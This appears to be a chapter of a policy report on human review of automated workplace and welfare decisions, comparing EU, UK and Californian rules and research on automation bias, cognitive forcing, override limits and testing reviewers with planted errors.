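If software suspends a driver on Monday and an employee clears him on Friday, he has lost most of a week's income, but the company records a successful human review. For decisions like this, a person has to review the case before the decision takes effect, or the company has to compensate the driver for its mistake.

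### Changes to Article 22, and the British replacement

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, but a company currently has difficulty using this exception if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would have let companies use it even then. People would have kept the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

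The governments of the member states seem to have dropped the proposed change to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, no longer appeared to include it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had opposed the change and welcomed its removal. The text was still a draft, and the European Parliament also has to agree to any amendment.

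Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The new articles, which come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, generally allow organisations to automate significant decisions. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

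British law defines "solely automated" more clearly than EU law does. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. Under this definition, a bank in London can't avoid the safeguards by adding a token reviewer, but it has less reason to want one, because it may usually let the software decide and respond to complaints afterwards.

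### Platforms, high-risk systems and Californian employers

Article 22 covers borrowers, benefit claimants and workers. Newer laws have more specific rules for work, and they differ in what they require a person to do.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, applies to companies such as Uber whether or not their workers are employees. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful. There is no exception for consent or for contracts. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

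Under Article 11, a suspended worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

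That last duty was missing in the Robodebt scheme, where a successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and some kinds of task allocation. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

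Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, apart from a special rule for identifying people by their faces or other biometric data. An employer might therefore comply by having one trained employee watch the pattern of rejections and step in when something looks odd. This could catch a fault that affects thousands of applicants but miss an error in one applicant's record. The emphasis on awareness is also optimistic, because training about automation bias did not help people in the flight simulator notice events that the aid failed to flag.

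The employment rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to an article on the Uber fine in the National Law Review, an American legal publication. The article also warns that a system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

The directive's rules on suspension don't protect staff at an ordinary European warehouse, because it isn't a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management that would cover all workers and leave decisions about hiring, dismissal and pay to people. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, which might include such rules, for the last quarter of 2026. The act would not bind employers until the Parliament and the Council adopted it.

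### What counts as corroboration in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers ordinary employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and its main rules apply from 1 July 2027. The California Senate called it the first such law in the country when the legislature passed it (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*).

According to the National Law Review's summary, an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must then tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a person checked the result. The worker can ask for a description of the data the system used.

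To corroborate the output, the reviewer can use the data that produced it or other relevant information, such as evaluations, personnel files and the employee's work. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, adds peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer is not allowed to use it against the worker.

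A reviewer's conclusion depends heavily on which data she checks. Suppose that a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a picker because her scanner recorded nothing for two hours. A reviewer who opens the same scanner records will see the same gap and may well take it as corroboration. If she asks the picker's colleagues, she may learn that the conveyor belt had broken down. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier draft of the law required the employer to have the reviewer conduct "an independent investigation", which would have made it much harder to stop at the scanner records. The signed law doesn't require the reviewer to ask colleagues, although she must reject the output as misleading if she learns about the breakdown.

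Employers can also argue about the word "primarily". If a supervisor adds two lines about the picker's attitude, the company may claim that it relied on the supervisor's opinion as much as on the software. If that claim succeeded, the company would not have to corroborate the decision or notify the picker, who might then never learn that software was involved.

The signed law does not cover gig workers. Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, reported that an earlier version covered independent contractors, including those on gig platforms. The law therefore does not protect a Californian driver who loses his account because of a low rating, whereas in the EU a human will have to make the decision to close the account.

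California's Labor Commissioner and government prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing SB 947. Employees can sue under the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them collect penalties on the state's behalf, but they can't use SB 947 to recover lost wages or damages for distress. The usual penalty is $500 per violation. The National Law Review article, which favours stronger rights for workers, describes this as far too weak.

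A rough calculation supports that view. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on a case instead of thirty, her employer saves $25. If the $500 penalty were the only one, short reviews would save the employer money overall as long as it expected to be penalized in fewer than one case in 20. Punitive damages and the worker's legal fees could make short reviews much riskier, but only if the worker or the Labor Commissioner finds out how long the reviewer spent.

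### What the reviewer gets

The table compares the conditions each set of rules creates for the human reviewer. The first row includes the data protection authorities' guidelines, and the last is based on the lawyers' summaries of SB 947.

| Rules | Information | Competence | Power to reverse | Time | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
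| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Facts and reasons behind the decision | Competence and training | Yes, including overrides | Enough staff, but no minimum per case | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and how to read its output | Competence and training | Yes, including stopping the system | "Necessary support" only | Not specified |
| California's SB 947 | The system's data or other evidence | None mentioned | Employer can't use output she rejects | None mentioned | General ban on retaliation |

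None of the rules sets a minimum time for a review. The directive's two-week limit protects workers from slow replies but may put more pressure on reviewers. If a platform receives 3,000 requests in a fortnight and its four reviewers each work 75 hours, they have six minutes per request. A regulator could say that four reviewers aren't enough, but the directive doesn't specify a number.

The Platform Work Directive is also the only one of these laws that expressly protects the people who oversee the system. A platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing this work. This protection seems useful even when the employer is honest, since a supervisor with throughput targets may fear that excusing a gap will hurt her own figures. It would also be relevant if UnitedHealth disciplined staff for departing from nH Predict, as alleged. California's ban on retaliation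 protects employees who exercise their rights, allege a violation or cooperate with an investigation, so it may not cover a reviewer who simply refuses to corroborate a dismissal.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, one of the researchers who ran the experiments on risk scores and race, thinks rules like these start from a mistaken assumption about people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep discretion, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

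Green argues that people mostly can't oversee automated systems in the way these policies require. In laboratory and field studies, people follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and the usual remedies, such as explanations and training, haven't reliably helped.

He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency that would struggle to justify a faulty or controversial algorithm can present it as safe because an official makes the final decision. The supplier can say that its product only advises. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, much as operators do in Elish's account, and nobody has to explain why the agency bought the system.

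Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. If the agency can't do this, he thinks it should go without the system rather than let the software decide alone.

His first argument is strong against any rule that requires only a signature. It is weaker against the Platform Work Directive, which is at least meant to change the conditions under which people review decisions. The experiments he relies on don't show how a trained reviewer would perform if she had the worker's explanation and didn't fear for her job. Allegheny County's call screeners, who had information of their own, noticed some of the tool's mistakes.

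The Amsterdam judgment and the SCHUFA ruling also count somewhat against Green's second argument, because the courts refused to let the companies use a human decision as a defence. But the cases took years, and most people who lose a loan or a job don't go to court. Green's remedy would work earlier, but none of the rules in the table requires an organisation to test, before relying on its reviewers, whether they catch errors. A platform might discover that they don't during its two-yearly evaluation.

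The remedy is also harder to apply to companies, which don't answer to voters. The nearest equivalent is probably approval by a works council, an elected body of employees that, in countries such as Germany, has a say when employers introduce monitoring technology. The council would represent staff, but not customers or rejected applicants.

### Contesting a decision, and paying for it

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that organisations put people into automated decisions for reasons besides catching errors, such as giving reasons, treating someone with respect or slowing a process down. Measuring reviewers only by accuracy overlooks these purposes. Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to state which purpose the person serves, because someone who listens well to a suspended driver may be bad at finding a fault in a statistical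 model.

A driver who has lost his income may appreciate a sympathetic conversation, but he would presumably prefer a correct decision. If the person he talks to can't change anything, the conversation may make him feel worse.

A right to contest the decision seems a better answer to Green, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing the error unaided. Kaminski and Jennifer Urban make the general case for it in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Uber's software, for example, suspended some drivers after classifying their routes as unnecessary detours taken to raise the fare. A reviewer who looks only at the route will see a detour. The driver can give her information that neither she nor the software had, such as that police had closed the road, and she can check it in a few minutes.

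Contesting a decision works less well for people who don't know the reason for it. A rejected job applicant can't point out an error in a score she has never seen, and someone who is ill or poor may give up. This is why the duties to notify and explain are important, and why employers object to them.

Newsom vetoed a 2025 version of the Californian bill. *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, reports that he considered it overly burdensome to make employers notify workers before using such a system. The 2026 bill required notice only after an employer had used the system against someone. A company with 10,000 employees that disciplines 100 of them in a year with the help of software would send 100 notices instead of at least 10,000. This is less work for the company, but the other 9,900 employees don't learn what data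 it collects about them until it uses the data against them. They also have less chance to point out a fault before somebody loses a job.

Human review costs an employer more than notices. If software recommends 600 warnings a month and a proper review takes half an hour, the employer needs 300 hours of work a month, or about two full-time staff. It could reduce the cost by having the software recommend fewer warnings, which would probably be good for workers too, or it could stop using the software and leave discipline to supervisors. SB 947 wouldn't apply to the supervisors' own decisions, so it wouldn't require a supervisor who dismisses a picker on a hunch to corroborate it.

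## Tests of ways to make human review work

In a hypothetical example, a company's system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 500 of them wrong, and people review them all. The reviewers catch 40% of the errors, which corrects 200 decisions. They wrongly reverse only 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, but that adds 285 errors. The company now has 585 wrong decisions instead of 500, and it also has to pay the reviewers.

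Now suppose the reviewers see only the 2,000 least certain cases, which contain 350 of the errors. At the same rates, they correct 140 wrong decisions and change about 50 correct ones to wrong ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls to about 410.

The reviewers are no more skilled than before, but 17.5% of the decisions they see are wrong instead of 5%. If c is the share of errors they catch, s the share of correct decisions they spoil, and p the share of wrong decisions among the cases they see, review reduces the number of errors only if

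cp > s(1 − p).

If reviewers correct 40% of the system's wrong decisions (c) and spoil 3% of its correct ones (s), review reduces the total number of errors only if the system gets more than about 7% of decisions wrong (p). If the system improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the same reviewers reduce errors only if they spoil fewer than about four in a thousand correct decisions.

This counts all errors as equally harmful. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions would still be worthwhile if the average error reviewers corrected did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average error they introduced. Otherwise the company has to raise c, lower s or raise p. Researchers have tested ways of doing each, mostly outside working organisations.

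### Making people think first

One way to raise c is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt professionals before they settle on the obvious answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

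When the system suggested the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing function. Their share of right answers was 8% without the forcing function and 27% with it. People without the system chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

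Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% without forcing and 57% with it). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people rely less on correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the system was right. This estimate is rough, and the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forcing helps only with systems that are wrong fairly often. With a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

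The three forcing functions worked about equally well, so a company can reasonably choose the one that takes the least time. A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 cases would take more than 80 hours. Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide, because participants who liked the system more did worse when the system was wrong.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

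Training to reduce diagnostic errors also had mixed results before doctors used such systems. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to recognise their own biases made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not help medical students.

A milder approach is to explain only part of the answer, so people must work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions worked less well than complete ones.

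Whether explanations reduce overreliance may depend on how easy the answer is to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. People can check a proposed path by adding up a few numbers, but they have no comparable way to check whether an applicant will make a good manager.

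The test closest to professional work is *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which clinicians consulted an AI system either before or after reaching their own diagnosis. Those who decided first took 688 seconds per case on average and the others 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Six participants in the decide-first group ignored the instruction, and without them that group's average was 723 seconds, significantly longer than the other group's.

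Clinicians who consulted the system second scored 14.9% higher on the decisions that mattered for treatment than clinicians who used only conventional resources. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These results show that the system was useful as a second opinion, but they don't show that consulting it second is better than consulting it first. A company that wants its reviewers to decide first should probably hide the system's answer until they have entered their own, since some clinicians failed to decide first even in a trial.

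Changing the form of the output may take less time. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, people decided whether to call the police in an emergency. They tended to follow a biased system when it recommended calling, but the bias did not affect their decisions when the system only flagged a risk of violence. Clinicians still made some use of flags from an unbiased system. However, flags also have less influence when they are right.

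### Sending people only some of the cases

The hypothetical company raised p by referring only uncertain cases to people. At five minutes per case, this also cut review time from 833 hours for 10,000 cases to 167 hours for 2,000.

The example assumes that reviewers do as well on uncertain cases as on the rest, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for them. Reviewing the 2,000 cases would still do slightly more good than harm if reviewers caught only 15% of the errors, or if they wrongly changed 8% of the correct decisions, but not if both happened.

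A worse problem is that 150 errors remain among the 8,000 cases nobody reviews. If the system applies a bad rule, the cases it gets wrong may not look uncertain. Robodebt's income averaging produced an exact debt whether or not the person's earnings had been steady. Zalando's filter on overrides could similarly miss errors in the software's forecast, because it used that forecast to judge managers' prices. A company that refers only uncertain cases for review therefore also needs to check a random sample of the others.

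Another option is to refer cases for further review when a person and the system disagree. Breast screening clinics already do this with two people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* explains that two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently and an arbitration step settles any disagreement, though the procedure varies considerably between screening programmes.

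*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* studied an AI system as one of the readers of photographs of the back of the eye. It points out that arbitration can correct the system's errors only if the human readers don't make the same ones. Suppose the system gets 500 cases wrong and its human partner makes the same mistake in 100 of them. The two readers agree on those 100 cases, so even a very good arbitrator will never see them.

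This method reduces automation bias because the first person reads each case without seeing the system's answer. But that person still has to read every case, so the method saves much less work than referring only uncertain cases to a person. How readily the system should flag a photograph as suspicious also depends on the reader it is paired with. The paper suggests that a more sensitive system may complement a reader who seldom reports disease, while a system that flags fewer photographs may be better where false alarms are the main concern.

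### Rationing exceptions

A limit on overrides is meant to lower s by making people save their overrides for the cases where they matter most. The vending-machine retailer got better results when workers could change at most two products per machine than when they could change as many as they liked. Deciding when to use an override is harder for a caseworker, because she doesn't know who will come in tomorrow.

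*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out when a caseworker should override a rule if she has a limited number of overrides. In the paper's model, the rule gives each scarce place in transitional housing to the more vulnerable of two households. The caseworker can override it when the other household would benefit more, but only K times in T periods. She should use an override now if the gain is larger than what she could expect from saving it for later.

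Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two decisions to make. Half the time the rule makes the better choice, so an override would gain nothing. The other half of the time, an override would improve welfare by an average of 10 points. Saving the override for the second decision therefore gains 5 points on average, so she should use it on the first only if it would gain more than 5 there.

How often this happens depends on how much the gains vary. If every useful override gains between 8 and 12, she should override at the first opportunity, which is the first decision in half of all cases. If nine useful overrides in ten gain only 2 and the tenth gains 82, the average is still 10, but she should wait for the rare case, perhaps a family in immediate danger. Only one first decision in 20 would then justify an override. Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change her choices, because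 the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. An agency that sets a limit therefore needs to know whether it faces many similar exceptions or a few very important ones.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignments more often when people had recently moved out and freed places, and less often when services were full. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. They may have been rationing their exceptions, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. The researchers also had to reconstruct the usual rule from past assignments, and the records do not show whether a formal limit would improve caseworkers' decisions.

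A limit on overrides costs an agency little money, but it may hurt people who arrive after the caseworker has used her last one. In the model, an override also counts as a gain when it helps a less vulnerable household that would benefit more. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first would call many of these overrides mistakes.

### Planting errors

A company can't calculate whether its review process helps unless it knows c and s. It can measure them by giving reviewers some cases with known answers. Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a basis for paying reviewers, but planted errors are also useful as a test.

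Researchers already use the method. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes its use by Dratsch and colleagues in the mammogram experiment, where wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The paper cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

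In an article for the Greek news site ot.gr, Matthaios Mantzios, a consultant who helps draft European standards for the AI Act, recommends a similar test for companies. He suggests that they mix wrong proposals with correct ones and decide beforehand how many errors reviewers have to catch. Without the correct proposals, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. He doesn't report results from a company that has tried it.

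A useful test needs many cases. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, while catching 40 of 100 narrows the range to about 30% to 50%. The company also has to pay for the time reviewers spend on invented cases and make sure no planted dismissal reaches a real employee.

If reviewers miss errors, Mantzios advises looking at the screen they use before giving them more training. On many screens, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means choosing a reason, writing an explanation and sometimes getting someone else's approval. Each requirement may have a sensible purpose, but together they discourage disagreement.

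### What the records can show

Most companies already have some evidence in their logs of whether human review works, but the figure they are most likely to look at, the override rate, is the easiest to misread. In the opening example, 59% of the reviewers' reversals are mistakes. The override rate still looks almost perfect, because reviewers reverse 4.9% of decisions (485 of 10,000) and the system is wrong 5% of the time.

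Differences between reviewers' override rates are more informative. If a company assigns similar cases at random and one reviewer overrides 1% of the system's decisions while another overrides 12%, they can't both be right about how often the system errs. An override rate that doesn't change after a known software fault also suggests that review isn't working.

A company can use the time spent on each case to identify some reviews that didn't happen. Someone who approves a ten-page file in four seconds hasn't read it. Spending ten minutes on the file doesn't prove that someone reviewed it, since they may have been on the phone. The company can also compare reviewers' workload with the time available. Mantzios gives the example of a reviewer who has to get through sixty cases an hour, and argues that by allowing only a minute for each, the company has more or less settled the result in advance.

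The best evidence is whether the reversals were right. In our example, carefully rechecking 100 randomly chosen reversals would show that about 41 were right and 59 were wrong. The company also has to sample the 9,515 decisions that reviewers approved, because 300 of them are errors. A sample of 400 would contain about 13 errors. The company could estimate both c and s from the two samples together, without planting any test cases.

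Second reviewers should not know what the system or the first reviewer decided, or they may simply agree. The alternative is to wait for real outcomes, but this is limited by the selective labels problem: when a reviewer turns an approval into a refusal, no one can observe what would have happened under the approval.

The company should also track reversed cases through to their final outcome. Mantzios points out that a button that records disagreement without changing the decision provides little oversight.

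### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Reviewers with enough power and knowledge can still do the job badly because it is dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theory that an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, knowledge of the risks, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. The legal requirements for reviewers mostly concern power and competence, and motivation is much harder to require by law.

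In four workshops, people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how a language model had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the model's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Some picked answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may be good for morale, but those answers are unlikely to contain most of the model's grading errors.

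Participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system reached its decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve design considerations but didn't test whether following them would help people catch more errors.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried some of the ideas in a real job. They followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to review at least five conversations a week between statistics students, 159 in all, and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the workload tolerable and had enough freedom, but they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students and other tutors, and not knowing whether their comments made any difference.

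The researchers made six changes to the software for the final weeks. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more interesting, and a way of sharing cases gave them a sense of community. They still doubted, with good reason, that their work had any effect. The university used their feedback to update the assistant only once during the study, a problem that a better interface couldn't fix. Eight tutors are too few for statistical conclusions, and the study examined their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught.

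### Consulting workers before the system arrives

Reviewers who check individual decisions can't do much about a bad rule, such as the one that made Amazon's warehouse workers make up for their breaks. Consulting workers before a rule takes effect is one way to find such problems.

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, gives more detail on the OECD's experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system whose design the researchers could alter to change productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version they thought would improve job quality while preserving the firm's productivity gains.

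The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulated system and relies on participants' opinions of the design. Nobody has shown that the system would work as well after a year of real use. Milanez also calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries. Germany, with its works councils, may be a favourable place to start.

Consultation takes working time and may delay a system. It also helps only if the firm can still change the design. Social Europe argues that inviting workers to comment shortly before installation gives them no real influence, and calls instead for collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems and any major changes to them. Timing is especially important when a firm buys its software. Once the firm has signed the contract, a manager whose workers object to how the software counts their breaks may have to ask the supplier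 whether anyone can change it.
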